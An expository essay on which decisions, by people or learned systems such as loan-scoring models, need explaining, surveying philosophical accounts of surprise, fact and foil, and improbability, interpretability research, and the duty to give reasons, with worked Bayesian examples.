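# When a Decision Requires an Explanation: Criteria for Human and Machine Decision-Makers

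## What it means for a decision to need an explanation

People and institutions constantly make decisions about others, but only a few of those decisions prompt anyone to ask for reasons. If a bank refuses a loan application, the applicant will very likely ask why, and most people would think the question fair. If a film service recommends a comedy, the subscriber will watch it or scroll past it. If an experienced doctor orders a routine blood test, the patient will probably just have the test.

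Each of these decisions could be explained, and software may well have produced both the refusal and the recommendation, so something else must determine which ones need an explanation. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Importance of Interpretability* attributes the difference to consequences and expectations. A bad film recommendation does little harm, whereas a refusal may come as a complete surprise to an applicant, who then needs an account that reconciles it with what he or she expected. The example of the doctor comes from *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), which observes that new doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues but experienced doctors do not, because the risk of error has fallen and the doctor's time has become more valuable.

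Whether a decision needs explaining depends in part on who is asking, so the examples are less clear-cut than they look. Molnar says he always wonders why a service has picked a particular film or product. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that an engineer who has to debug a postal code sorter or look for security holes in it needs an explanation, though the sorter is a stock example of a system that nobody needs explained. A medical student standing beside the experienced doctor has good reason to ask about the blood test.

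### Three senses of "need"

Writers on the subject use "need" for a feeling, for a reason and for a duty, and they often slide from one to another.

The feeling that something needs an explanation is a matter for psychology. In *A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity*, Liquin and Lombrozo (2020) use "explanation-seeking curiosity" to mean the state that moves a person to seek an explanation, and they stress that it is selective. Hardly anyone wonders why a particular tree is 57 feet tall, but someone might if every tree around it were 56 feet tall, or if they believed that the species never grew past 50.

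In the strict sense, a "need for explanation" means having good reason to seek one. Grimm (2008), in *Explanatory Inquiry and the Need for Explanation*, distinguishes a practical need from an epistemic one, which concerns knowledge and understanding for their own sake. A leaking roof is in practical need of explanation for its owner, but not for a stranger with no stake in it. The epistemic need does not depend on a person's interests in this way. Grimm treats curiosity as the sign of an epistemic need, which leaves open what about a situation creates that need.

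In *Explanatory Obligations*, Khalifa and Millson (2020) argue that a person has to explain something exactly when her role makes her responsible for answering why it is so. On that view, the loan officer owes the applicant an answer, but the bank's security guard does not, even if the guard knows it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues focus instead on the decision, asking whether it affected someone else, whether there is value in knowing that it was wrong, and whether there is reason to suspect that it was.

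In ordinary cases, a decision can need an explanation in one of the three senses but not in another. An applicant whom six banks have turned down may not be puzzled by a seventh refusal, yet she has more reason than ever to find out what is wrong. The film subscriber may be idly curious even though the service owes no explanation. Company directors may have to give shareholders a public account of a decision that nobody finds odd. Evidence about one sense therefore does not carry over to another without further argument. For example, if people ask "why?" more often after a surprising decision, that is evidence of their curiosity, but it does not settle whether anyone has a duty to answer them.

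### What counts as an explanation

An explanation of a decision is an account of how the inputs or reasons led to the outcome, in terms its recipient can understand. Doshi-Velez and colleagues define it in nearly the same way and add that an observer should be able to tell from it how far a given input influenced or settled the result. In practice, an explanation has to answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently or two different cases came out alike. For example, a refused loan applicant might learn that income counted most, that a slightly higher income would have been enough, or that a neighbour on the same salary got the loan because he had never missed a payment.

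Many true replies fail to explain a decision. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, imagine a bank telling a loan applicant that the algorithm outputted a "no". That may well be a reason why the loan was not granted, but it helps the applicant about as much as "because I said so" helps a child who wants a second piece of candy. Both replies appeal to an authority and give no insight into how the answer came about.

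Which reason counts as an explanation depends on who is asking and why. Suppose someone asks why a certain car is red. It might be because the car reflects light of roughly 625 to 740 nanometres, because somebody painted it, because its owner's favourite colour is red, or because the dealer had no other colour in stock. More than one of these can be true at once, but a physics class wants the wavelengths, and a friend who knows that the owner dislikes red wants to hear about the dealer. An older philosophical view treats explanation as a relation out in the world. Robert Nozick, for example, held that one truth either explains another or does not, whether or not anybody knows it. Such an account leaves out the person asking, so it cannot distinguish an explanation from the many other reasons one could cite. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) reports that numerous authors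 have made the same complaint about the early formal theories of explanation, which paid too little attention to the receiver and to what had prompted the need for an explanation.

Besold and Uckelman set three conditions that turn a reason into a practical explanation in a given context:

- It is relevant to the purpose of the question.
- It gives the hearer the power to act in a more informed way.
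- It at least approximates the truth, though it need not be strictly true.

"The algorithm outputted a 'no'" meets only the last condition. "Your debts are too high for your income" meets all three, if that is roughly how the bank reached its decision.

The condition on truth is the most contentious. Its defence comes from the history of science. The atomic models of Thomson, Rutherford and Bohr each explained a good deal, although physicists replaced each of them in turn. Besold and Uckelman set aside the question of how much truth an explanation requires, but it is hard to avoid in lending. Suppose a bank gives an applicant an approximately true explanation for refusing her, and she pays off her debts because of it. The bank then refuses her again because her postcode had mattered more all along. A loose standard of truth seems better suited to teaching than to disputes.

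They also conclude that no one can determine whether something is an explanation for someone else, because each person's beliefs are private. This conclusion looks too strong. Even without knowing each applicant's beliefs, a bank can safely assume that most refused applicants want to know what counted against them and what they could change, and a letter that addresses both will serve most of them.

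Besold and Uckelman remark in a note that a rationalisation, a plausible story that the decision-maker constructs afterwards, is not an adequate explanation. This rule is hard to apply because people are often wrong about their own reasons after the event. A skilful rationalisation can also meet the well-known criteria for a good explanation cited in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020), which are relevance, comprehensibility and persuasiveness, meaning that the user accepts the explanation.

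Explanation also differs from justification, which shows that a decision was right or that its maker deserves trust. A surgeon who says they postponed an urgent operation because of the phase of the moon has explained the delay but not justified it. Conversely, if an automatic landing system has fewer safety incidents than human pilots, its record may justify using it but does not explain why the system aborted a particular landing. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that such statistical evidence cannot settle blame for a single decision.

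An explanation also does not require full disclosure of the mechanism. A loan officer can explain a decision without describing the signals between her neurons, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that describing the flow of bits through a computer is just as unnecessary. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, an examiner can resubmit the application with only the applicant's race changed and compare the results, without examining the system's internal workings. But software can easily infer such traits from other data, such as shopping patterns, so an unchanged result does not prove that race played no part.

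### Learned systems and their reasons

A programmer can write a lending rule by hand, such as one that refuses applicants whose debts exceed half of their yearly income. If someone asks why an applicant was refused, the programmer can point to that line of code.

To build a learned system, developers collect past cases, perhaps a hundred thousand loans with a record of whether each borrower repaid, and choose a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure then changes those numbers little by little until the formula's outputs fit the records well. Nobody writes down a rule about debt. In a neural network, the kind of learned system behind today's chatbots, the formula consists of many simple units called neurons, each of which combines the numbers it receives and passes on a result. Training may find a different pattern from the one the designers had in mind. Molnar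 describes an image classifier that relied on the snow in pictures to tell huskies from wolves.

Drawing on the researcher Jenna Burrell, Besold and Uckelman give three reasons why such a system may be opaque: the owner may keep it secret, the person affected may be unable to read code, or the mathematics may involve so many quantities at once that it matches no human style of reasoning. The first two affect outsiders, but the third also affects the designers, who can look up every number in the formula and still be unable to say what the numbers mean together. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares the designers' position with that of the people who ran steam engines before there was a science of thermodynamics.

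Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers first hoped to find one neuron per concept in language models. When that failed, they turned to combinations of neurons, but different teams found different combinations in the same model. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than this history suggests. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, a 2023 project of his judged about 2% of neurons readable. From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he now estimates that nearly 90% of "neuron poles" (roughly, the two directions in which a neuron can respond) have one main job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron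 too loosely and does not much change the overall picture. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), calls the work an important update but adds that the two percentages are not directly comparable.

Even if the new figure holds up, a list of what each neuron responds to does not yet explain why a loan was refused. That requires showing how the parts combined to give this result for this applicant. People may also see reasons where there are none. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point to findings that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations for untrained networks, whose numbers are still random. The plausibility of an explanation is weak evidence that it correctly describes a trained system, much as it is for a person's account of their own motives.

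Explaining a whole system is a separate task from explaining one of its decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the first global and the second local. A refused loan applicant wants a local explanation, while a regulator who suspects discrimination may need a global one, because some kinds of bias show up only across many cases. Besold and Uckelman observe that before a decision one can usually describe only the general mechanism, whereas afterwards one can also give the grounds for the particular case. A local explanation may be possible even when a global one is not. Designers who cannot summarise everything their lending system has learned may still be able to show, by varying the inputs, that one applicant was refused because of payment history and another because of income.

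### Three features and four kinds of evidence

Attempts to say which decisions need explaining often use three features: significance, surprise and incompleteness. Significance is how much a decision affects people, especially people other than the decision-maker. Surprise is how far a decision differs from what an observer expected. Incompleteness is a gap in what the decision-maker knows, or in how its task was specified, that a measured error rate does not capture.

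The refused loan can have all of these features. It may keep a family from buying a house, the applicant presumably hoped for a yes, and a system tuned only to predict defaults does not account for the bank's duty not to discriminate. With the comedy, only an evening is at stake. The blood test may matter a great deal to the patient's health, but it surprises nobody and is backed by long medical experience. Because the loan differs from the comedy in several ways, comparing the two cannot show which feature makes an explanation necessary, or whether any one of them would be enough alone.

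Philosophical argument, law, experiments and surveys each help answer part of this question. Argument can test a proposed criterion against cases, and one good counterexample may be enough to refute it, but argument can't show how often people actually ask for explanations. Legal rules show where a society has made giving reasons a duty. Doshi-Velez and colleagues chose to study law because it is concrete enough that people can agree on what a rule is even when they disagree about whether it is right. They also concede that the rules are partly a product of historical accident, so a legal duty is imperfect evidence of a moral one. Experiments can separate features that usually occur together, and can record what people do as well as what they say, but they measure what leads people to ask for an explanation, not what should. Surveys reach more people and cover more kinds of decision, but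 saying yes to an explanation takes no effort, whereas reading one takes time, so the answers may well overstate how much people would use the explanations they ask for.

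## Philosophical accounts of which facts need explaining

Philosophers have written much more about what makes an explanation good than about which facts need one. The most prominent answer to the second question is that a fact needs explaining for someone because it surprises that person. Grimm finds this answer in Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of American pragmatism, and in Carl Hempel, a twentieth-century philosopher of science.

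### Surprise

Grimm's counterexample is a squeaking bicycle wheel. The owner has heard the squeak on every ride for months and expects to hear it again, but the squeak still needs explaining.

A defender of the surprise account might answer that the squeak was surprising once, and that perhaps what matters is how likely the person would have thought it before first learning of it. Grimm replies with the example of someone who has only ever seen green leaves and is surprised when they turn gold in autumn. The next summer, now that she knows leaves can be gold, she may start to wonder why they are green. She would never have thought green leaves unlikely, so her question can't be explained by her having once found them surprising.

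The green leaves are probably a better example than the bicycle wheel, because their color isn't a problem anyone is trying to fix. The bicycle's owner wants the noise to stop, so a defender could say that the wheel, like Grimm's leaking roof, is in practical but not epistemic need of explanation.

The surprise account also has the opposite problem, because most unexpected facts surprise nobody. *What Makes Something Surprising?* (Baras and Na'aman, 2022) gives as examples the exact number of specks of dust on a desk and the 190-word length of its own abstract. Readers could not have predicted either number, but neither matters to them. The paper proposes that surprise is fitting only when something is both unexpected and significant to the person, for personal, moral, aesthetic or intellectual reasons. A reaction is fitting when the fact merits it, as a dangerous bear merits fear, whether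 or not anyone has that reaction.

This repairs the account of surprise, but Baras and Na'aman deny that the repaired account also determines which facts need explaining. The winner of a million-dollar lottery is rightly astonished but has no reason to think that anything but chance was involved. After a coin has landed heads a thousand times, nobody is surprised by the next head, yet something other than chance must explain it. Whether surprise leads people to ask "why?" is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

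### Fact and foil

Grimm's own account begins with the thought that things might have been otherwise. When someone learns that the tide is low, that fact and her sense that the tide might have been high together make her curious. Grimm calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil, terms he borrows from the philosophers Alan Garfinkel and Peter Lipton. The fact and foil need explaining as a pair, and an explanation has to identify what made the difference between them.

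Grimm's main example comes from Brian Greene's popular book on string theory. The tau, an elementary particle, weighs about 3,520 times as much as an electron, and Greene suggests that such numbers are puzzling because they look random. Grimm disagrees, since physicists could still ask why the ratio was three and not two if it were a neat three to one. He thinks the tau's mass is puzzling because other elementary particles have different masses, so a particle evidently could have had a different one. String theory is an attempt to explain these differences by the way tiny strings vibrate.

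People can imagine alternatives to anything, so Grimm limits the relevant foils to those that a person takes to be live possibilities for that kind of thing. If corn in a certain field grows to between six and eight feet, a person may wonder why a particular stalk reached seven feet and not eight, but not why it failed to reach 7,000. If asked why a window shattered by a brick did not turn into a frog, most people would refuse to answer and say that windows can't do that. Someone raised to believe in magic might take the question seriously and answer that the brick had been sprinkled with newt's oil. Grimm also allows for chance. If a sample of radon decays at one moment and might equally have decayed a little later, a person who regards the timing as pure chance will not look for what made the difference.

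These limits rule out absurd foils but leave many ordinary ones. Liquin and Lombrozo's 57-foot tree could easily have been a foot shorter, and nobody thinks its height is pure chance, yet almost no one is curious about it. The same is true of the dust on the desk. Grimm could reply that such facts can make someone curious, which is all he needs for his account of what curiosity responds to. But then nearly every fact needs explaining to some degree, and the account doesn't explain why people ask about so few of them. Seeing a live alternative seems necessary for asking "why?", but something else must determine which of the many facts that meet this condition people ask about.

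Grimm does leave a place for surprise. Sometimes a person wants to know which of several possibilities came about and why, as with high and low tides. At other times she observes something she would have ruled out, and then either her sense of what is possible was wrong or she has misread the situation. He regards this second kind of puzzlement as special because it requires her to revise beliefs she was using to ask questions.

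### Fitting the map

The philosophers Wong and Yudell (2015) recognize only something like this second kind. They compare a person's understanding of the world to a map, which supplies the concepts and beliefs she needs to ask for an explanation. On their view, a phenomenon needs explaining only when it does not fit the map, meaning that it is incompatible with the rest of the map or highly unlikely given the rest. They accept that some cases will be borderline, because there is no exact point at which an event becomes unlikely enough to need explaining.

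The account is normative because it concerns what people have good reason to do. Someone may overlook a misfit, or may not ask about it because she believes, rightly or wrongly, that she already knows why the thing happened. Neither affects whether she has reason to look for an explanation. In the account's example, a man called Winfred wins three times in a row after fortune cookies predicted that he would. His wins need explaining on an ordinary map, but not on Winfred's map, where fortune cookies work, because he thinks he already has the explanation.

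The account handles the tree and the dust well. A tree of 57 feet fits anyone's map of trees, so there is no reason to ask about it. The account does less well with the green leaves, which also fit, and with a good deal of science. The regularity of the tides was on people's maps long before they could explain it, and it was surely worth asking about. The account could treat an unexplained regularity as a gap in the map, and count gaps as misfits, but it would then have the same difficulty as Grimm's, because every map is full of gaps.

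### Why low probability is not enough

Both the surprise account and the map account rely on the idea that some events are unlikely, but improbability alone does not make a fact need explaining. *Calling for Explanation* (Baras 2022), the first book devoted to the subject, gives the example of an ordinary-looking coin that lands heads, tails, heads, tails, and so on for 97 tosses. Almost anyone would conclude that this was no accident. Nobody would have thought so if the coin had produced a jumble beginning HHHTHTHTT, even though a fair coin gives each of the 2⁹⁷ possible runs (about 1.6 × 10²⁹) the same probability.

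What separates the two runs is how well they fit hypotheses that were already worth considering. Suppose that before the first toss, someone puts the odds at one to a million that a hidden device makes the coin alternate, starting with heads. If the device exists, the alternating run is certain. If the coin is fair, the run has probability 2⁻⁹⁷. Bayes's theorem tells her to multiply her prior odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

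10⁻⁶ × (1 / 2⁻⁹⁷) = 10⁻⁶ × 2⁹⁷ ≈ 1.6 × 10²³

She began with odds of a million to one against the device and should end with odds of about 10²³ to one in favour of it. (If the device were equally likely to start with tails, these final odds would be half as large, which makes no practical difference.) Even a far more sceptical person should change her mind, unless her prior odds were below about one in 10²⁹.

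One could also invent a device built to produce exactly the jumble, and the jumble would raise its odds by the same factor of 2⁹⁷. But nobody had any reason to expect that device in particular. Suppose she gives odds of one to a million that someone has rigged the coin to produce some particular run, and spreads those odds evenly over all 2⁹⁷ runs. The odds of the device for this jumble then start at 10⁻⁶ × 2⁻⁹⁷ and rise to 10⁻⁶, so her suspicion that someone rigged the coin is exactly as strong as it was before the tosses.

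Baras (2019), in *A strike against a striking principle*, states the general condition. Let C be the belief that the coin is fair and E the observed run. Confidence in C should fall below one half exactly when

P(C) / P(not-C) < P(E | not-C) / P(E | C)

The observer only needs grounds to think that an unfair coin would make some runs, including E, more likely than others. She does not need to know how the coin was tampered with. Baras says she has such grounds, because natural constraints often produce simple patterns and human interference tends to produce things that mean something to people.

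Whether a pattern is telling therefore depends on what the observer knows. Twenty rolls of a die that come up 42321261124654416224 give no cause for suspicion unless somebody wrote down that sequence beforehand. It also depends on how the outcome is described. Wong and Yudell make a similar point about water that may freeze or stay liquid. Described molecule by molecule, either final state is extremely unlikely, but in everyday terms only ice would be out of place in a warm room.

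A fact may not even need to be improbable to call for explanation. The main example in Baras's *How Can Necessary Facts Call for Explanation?* is a calculator keypad. Typing the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal forwards and then backwards gives a six-digit number, such as 123321 or 951159. There are 16 such numbers, and all of them are divisible by 37. Standard probability theory assigns this fact a probability of 1, as it does every logical truth, yet the fact plainly calls for explanation. The three digits always go up or down in equal steps, so they have the form a, a + d, a + 2d, and the six-digit number equals 1221 × (91a + 10d). This is divisible by 37 because 1221 is 33 × 37. Low probability in the ordinary sense therefore can't be why the fact calls for explanation, though someone who had not seen the proof might well have bet against the pattern.

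### Horwich on surprise

Paul Horwich proposed in 1982 that an improbable event is surprising only if it also casts doubt on the beliefs that made it seem improbable. Rolling ten fives in a row makes one doubt that a die is fair, but rolling 1642346124 does not. Horwich was discussing whether a theory gains extra support by predicting surprising things, and he concluded that it does not. Other philosophers later adopted his remark as an account of which facts need explaining.

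Baras (2019), in *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?*, shows that the remark contains two separate ideas. The first is that the event makes the background beliefs much less probable, and Horwich told Baras in correspondence that this is his official view. The second is that some rival hypothesis would make the event highly probable. The first can be true without the second. Suppose an observer is 90 per cent sure of her background beliefs and then sees an event to which she had given a probability of one in a thousand. If her confidence drops to 50 per cent, the event had a probability of only one in two hundred even if those beliefs were false. The event has made her beliefs much less probable, although no rival hypothesis made it likely.

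Two earlier critics, George Schlesinger and David Harker, had objected that we can remain surprised even after ruling out every alternative hypothesis. If we examine a die, establish beyond doubt that it is fair and then roll ten fives, we are more amazed than ever. Baras thinks this confuses feeling surprised with having reason to expect an explanation. If the die really is fair, the ten fives were a coincidence and there is no further explanation to find.

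His own objection is that the official view gets the order wrong. He argues that we begin to doubt the die is fair because ten fives seem to need an explanation that a fair die cannot provide, so the doubt cannot be what makes them need one. This is less convincing than it looks, because in the coin calculation the doubt follows from the prior odds and the two probabilities, without any judgment that the run needs explaining. A follower of Horwich could accept that the doubt comes first. That order is a problem instead for philosophers who use "this calls for explanation" as an independent premise, for instance to argue that the universe must have had a designer because its physical constants happen to permit life.

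Horwich's second idea needs a restriction on which rival hypotheses count. Without one, the hypothesis that a magician is especially fond of 1642346124 would mean that run needs explaining too. Horwich admits only rivals with a non-negligible prior probability. Baras concedes that this gives the right verdicts, but Bayes's theorem alone then produces them. Joshua Schechter suggested counting salient hypotheses instead, which would include the tooth fairy when a child finds a coin under the pillow. Baras replies that a demon hypothesis with a prior probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ should not give anybody a reason to believe anything, however readily it comes to mind.

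### Extraordinary types

Schlesinger's own proposal was that a fact needs explaining when it belongs to a very improbable type of fact. Baras developed this idea in *Calling for Explanation: An Extraordinary Account*, an article written before the book. The die rolls 12345612345612345612 and 21454523332651115654 are equally unlikely as individual runs, but the first is orderly, and very few possible runs are, while the second is disorderly, like most runs. The same reasoning applies to the 97 tosses, since only two of the 2⁹⁷ possible runs alternate strictly and nearly all the others are jumbles.

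Disorder can also make a fact need explaining, so order is not the crucial feature. Baras gives the example of a thrown stone that moves about at random, up, down and sideways, which needs explaining because stones hardly ever move like that. The account also covers the coin that has landed heads a thousand times. Baras asks how probable the type would be given everything known about the set-up except the observed results, so an extraordinary run stays extraordinary even after the observer has come to expect it.

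The obvious difficulty is deciding which types to count. Every run belongs to a type of which it is the only member, which is as improbable as a type can be. It also belongs to the type "runs of this length", which is certain to occur. Baras answers that people manage the same difficulty elsewhere. To estimate whether a healthy 51-year-old man will live another eleven years, an insurer has to compare him with some group, such as all men of his age, healthy ones, or healthy ones who take no exercise. No theory settles the choice, but insurers still make useful estimates. This shows that people can often recognise a sensible type. As Baras admits, however, without a rule for picking types it is hard to find a case that would refute the account, so its success with the familiar examples is less impressive than it seems. Harker's rival proposal, that a fact needs explaining when it goes against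 an expectation, has nearly the same weakness, because one has to say why "not this exact run" does not count as an expectation.

### Is there one property to find?

All of these accounts assume that facts which need explaining have something in common. Baras gives up that assumption in the book. He rejects the view that some facts share a recognizable feature from which we infer that they must have an explanation of some special kind.

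He argues for this conclusion in two ways. First, he finds fault with each candidate for the shared property, including improbability, simplicity, significance and the appearance of having an author. Second, he argues that we can do without such a property. The alternating coin, a monkey that types a sentence of good English and two people who keep turning up in the same cafés all seem to need explaining. In each case, past experience makes some hypothesis (a trick, a trainer, a love affair) plausible beforehand, and the observation then greatly increases its probability. Saying that the facts also "call for explanation" adds nothing to this Bayesian reasoning.

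In the opening chapter, *Introducing an idea*, Baras also argues that the phrase has several meanings that people confuse. It can mean that a fact makes people curious, that curiosity about it is fitting, that we lack an explanation of it, that we have reason to look for one, or that we have reason to believe that a special kind of explanation exists. He places Grimm under the first meaning and Wong and Yudell under the fourth, and his own criticism concerns only the last. As an example of the confusion, he cites the philosophers Huw Price and Craig Callender, who seemed to disagree for years about whether the very orderly early state of the universe needs explaining. Both may be right, because Price meant that physicists have no explanation and should look for one, while Callender meant that a theory is not necessarily worse for leaving that state unexplained.

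Baras's argument therefore still allows that a fact can need explaining, in the sense that someone has good reason to seek an explanation. A person can have reason to investigate something even if it may be due to chance. But the argument does undermine the idea that we could list the facts, or decisions, that need explaining no matter who is considering them.

Bhogal (2024), in a review of *Calling for Explanation*, argues that ruling out candidates one at a time is a weak way for Baras to show that no property makes facts call for explanation, because hardly any philosophical concept would survive that test. Some of Baras's objections to the candidates seem to Bhogal more like requests for further detail. Bhogal also argues that Baras's own position does not fully account for some cases. If physicists found a beautiful poem on every subatomic particle, everyone would demand an explanation,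 although nobody has relevant experience of how particles get their markings. Baras admits that he has no full account of such cases.

Bhogal's more serious worry is circularity. Baras appeals to our experience that patterns usually have causes, but we may have reached that conclusion partly because we already treated patterns as non-accidental. If so, our past success cannot support the practice. Bhogal's scientific example is the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, which has almost exactly the same temperature, 2.725 degrees above absolute zero, in every direction. Cosmologists regarded this uniformity as a deep problem for the older Big Bang theories. If the temperatures had looked random, they would not have minded the lack of a satisfying explanation.

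The objection is strongest where nobody can check the answer independently, as with the origin of the universe. Decisions by people and institutions are usually easier to inspect. When a bank's refusals show a suspicious pattern, an auditor can open the files, find a mistyped income or an unlawful rule, and see whether the pattern disappears once the bank corrects the problem. Such experience does not depend on assuming from the start that the pattern was no accident, so Baras's replacement seems fairly well supported for ordinary decisions.

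### Two loan applicants

A loan decision illustrates how the accounts differ. Two people apply to the same bank for the same loan. Their incomes, debts and payment histories match, but one has been in her job four months longer. The bank lends to one and refuses the other. Low probability doesn't distinguish this decision as one that needs explaining, since any two complete files with their answers would be improbable in all their detail. On the other accounts, whether the decision needs explaining depends on the observer, who could be an outsider who trusts the bank to treat like cases alike, an employee who knows that the bank refuses everyone below a fixed score but has not looked up these two, or the refused applicant, who has learned from earlier refusals to expect worse treatment than people like the other applicant receive.

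| Account | Trusting outsider | Employee who knows of the cut-off | Applicant who expects bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Yes | No | No |
| Fact and foil | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless she thinks she knows the difference |
| Fit with a map | Yes | No | No, on her own map |
| Doubt about background beliefs (Horwich) | Yes | No | No |
| Extraordinary type | Yes, if "opposite answers to near-identical applicants" is a proper type | No | Yes |
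| Evidence for a plausible cause | Yes | No | Yes |

Everyone agrees about the outsider, which is perhaps why the example seems so clear at first. The employee knows that pairs like this often fall on opposite sides of the line, so nothing is out of place for her. She still needs an explanation only on Grimm's account, because she does not know what put these two on different sides. If she knew the bank had drawn lots between them, that need would presumably disappear.

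The applicant is the hardest case. She expected the refusal, so it neither surprises her nor disturbs her beliefs. Any account based on expectations will tend to find less need for explanation among people who are used to bad treatment, which seems wrong. Wong and Yudell can soften this result by saying that the refusal does not fit the map of someone who trusts the bank, as Winfred's wins do not fit an ordinary map. But the applicant's map may be more accurate. The extraordinary-types account avoids the problem by excluding earlier results from the estimate of how probable the type is. On Baras's approach, the earlier refusals are further evidence that something is wrong, just as the thousand heads are evidence about the coin.

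That approach also allows for degrees. Suppose, with invented figures, that the outsider thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the bank secretly uses applicants' postcodes, and that the two applicants live in different districts. A bank with sound methods would decide differently on such a pair one time in fifty, and a bank that used postcodes would do so half the time. Seeing the different decisions should raise her estimate from 1 per cent to about 20 per cent, which gives her a reason to ask for an explanation. A second, independent pair with different decisions would raise it to about 86 per cent, and she should then expect to learn that the bank uses postcodes.

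None of the verdicts in the table would change if the loan were for a bicycle instead of a house. The size of the loan affects the practical need and, on Baras and Na'aman's account, how fitting the applicant's surprise would be, but not whether the two answers fit together. These accounts also don't imply that the bank must reply to anyone. For Khalifa and Millson, that depends on the loan officer's role, and the officer may owe the refused applicant an answer even if nobody finds the decision odd.

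## When one person owes another an explanation

A fact can need explaining even when nobody owes anyone an explanation. The even temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang needed explaining, but nobody had a duty to explain it. A person can also owe an explanation to someone who already knows it, as when a pupil in a physics exam has to explain to the examiner why ice floats.

### Explaining as part of a role

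The exam fits Khalifa and Millson's view that a duty to explain comes with a person's role. They regard the force of this duty as social, and they argue that their account does better than rival accounts that trace that force to the demands of knowledge, the interests of the person asking, or both.

It is hard to tell from a purely epistemic account who owes an explanation to whom. Suppose a patient dies after a routine operation. The family, a reporter and a nurse from another ward all lack the same knowledge, so the death needs explaining to each of them. But the surgeon is the one who must answer, and the family are the people she must answer to, because of their roles rather than what any of them knows. An exam is also a problem for the account, because the examiner has no gap in his knowledge for the student's explanation to fill.

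The difficulty for a role-based account is specifying where the roles come from. If a bank's own rules determine what its loan officers are responsible for, the bank can escape the duty to explain by rewriting a job description. Most people would think such a bank was evading something it owed its applicants. Defending that reaction requires some account of what explanations are good for, in order to establish which roles should include giving them.

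### Effects on others, remedies and suspicion

Doshi-Velez and colleagues start from the fact that explanations have drawbacks. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. Having to explain a decision can improve it or make it worse, and an explanation sometimes lowers observers' trust. They suggest that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks under three conditions, which also describe when society regards a decision-maker as morally, socially or legally obliged to explain.

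One condition is that the decision affects someone other than the decision-maker. People who lose their own savings on the stock market can keep their strategy to themselves, but an investor who loses a client's money may well owe the client an explanation.

Knowing whether the decision was wrong must also have some value. In law, the usual use of an explanation is to seek compensation, but it can also help people make better decisions in future. A casino loses money when a gambler wins at roulette, but it has no claim to get the money back, and it would learn nothing useful from his reasons for the bet because the situation will not repeat itself.

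Finally, something about the inputs, the outcome or the integrity of the process must give reason to suspect an error. An input may be irrelevant, like the phase of the moon in the surgeon's decision, or forbidden, like race in a decision about housing. It may also be missing, as when a lender refuses an applicant without checking her credit report. An outcome is suspicious if two apparently identical people get different answers, or if two very different people get the same one. A single case can be enough, as when a self-driving car suddenly swerves off an empty road. Integrity is in doubt when decision-makers could profit at other people's expense, as company directors could at the expense of their shareholders.

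Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe all these grounds as conflicts with our expectations about how a decision will or should be made. The words "or should" matter for the loan applicant who has learned to expect bias. She expected the bank to refuse her but doesn't think it should have, so she has grounds for suspicion under this description that she would lack under one based on surprise. The description fits the directors less well. Shareholders may fully expect them to behave honestly and still want an explanation, because dishonesty would be profitable and hard to detect. An incentive to cheat makes error more likely without making any particular decision unexpected.

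Each condition is a matter of degree, and none is decisive alone. When an injury is serious and someone could clearly put it right, less evidence of a mistake is needed to justify asking for an explanation. Strong evidence of a mistake can justify asking even if the harm is fairly minor.

### Putting numbers on the trade-off

A simple formula shows how this trade-off might work. It is an illustration with invented figures, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues do not propose it themselves. A decision-maker should explain a decision when

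P(error) × P(the explanation reveals it) × value of correction > cost of explaining

Suppose that 5 per cent of a bank's loan refusals rest on a mistake and that an explanation would reveal half of those mistakes. Correcting one is worth €2,000 to the applicant, perhaps because she would otherwise have to borrow at a higher rate. The average benefit of an explanation is then 0.05 × 0.5 × €2,000 = €50. If an explanation costs €20 in staff time, the bank should give one.

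Film recommendations go wrong much more often. Say that a subscriber would dislike 40 per cent of them, that an explanation would expose one bad choice in ten, and that avoiding a bad film is worth 50 cents to her. The benefit of an explanation is then 0.4 × 0.1 × €0.50 = €0.02, which is less than the cost if we value the attention needed to read it at 10 cents.

Now suppose that the bank refuses somebody with a high income who has never missed a payment. Before the decision, there was a 5 per cent chance that the bank would mishandle her file. If it handled the file properly, it would refuse a person like her 4 per cent of the time, and if it mishandled the file, half the time. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of a mistake once she has received the refusal is

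(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.04) ≈ 0.40

The benefit of explaining rises from €50 to €400, although the loan is no larger than before.

| Decision | P(error) | P(explanation reveals it) | Value of correction | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal, large loan | 0.05 | 0.5 | €2,000 | €50 | €20 |
| Surprising refusal, large loan | 0.40 | 0.5 | €2,000 | €400 | €20 |
| Ordinary refusal, small loan | 0.05 | 0.5 | €200 | €5 | €20 |
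| Surprising refusal, small loan | 0.40 | 0.5 | €200 | €40 | €20 |
| Film recommendation | 0.40 | 0.1 | €0.50 | €0.02 | €0.10 |

The more significant a decision is, the more valuable it is to correct, and the more surprising it is, the more likely it is to be wrong. Because the value of correction is multiplied by the probability of error, a higher value can make up for a lower probability, and vice versa. With the small loan, only the surprising refusal is worth explaining. With the large loan, an explanation is worthwhile whenever the probability of error exceeds 2 per cent (€20 divided by 0.5 × €2,000), so the bank should explain many unsurprising refusals. A lender that made mistakes in only 1 per cent of cases would fall below that threshold, much as the experienced doctor does.

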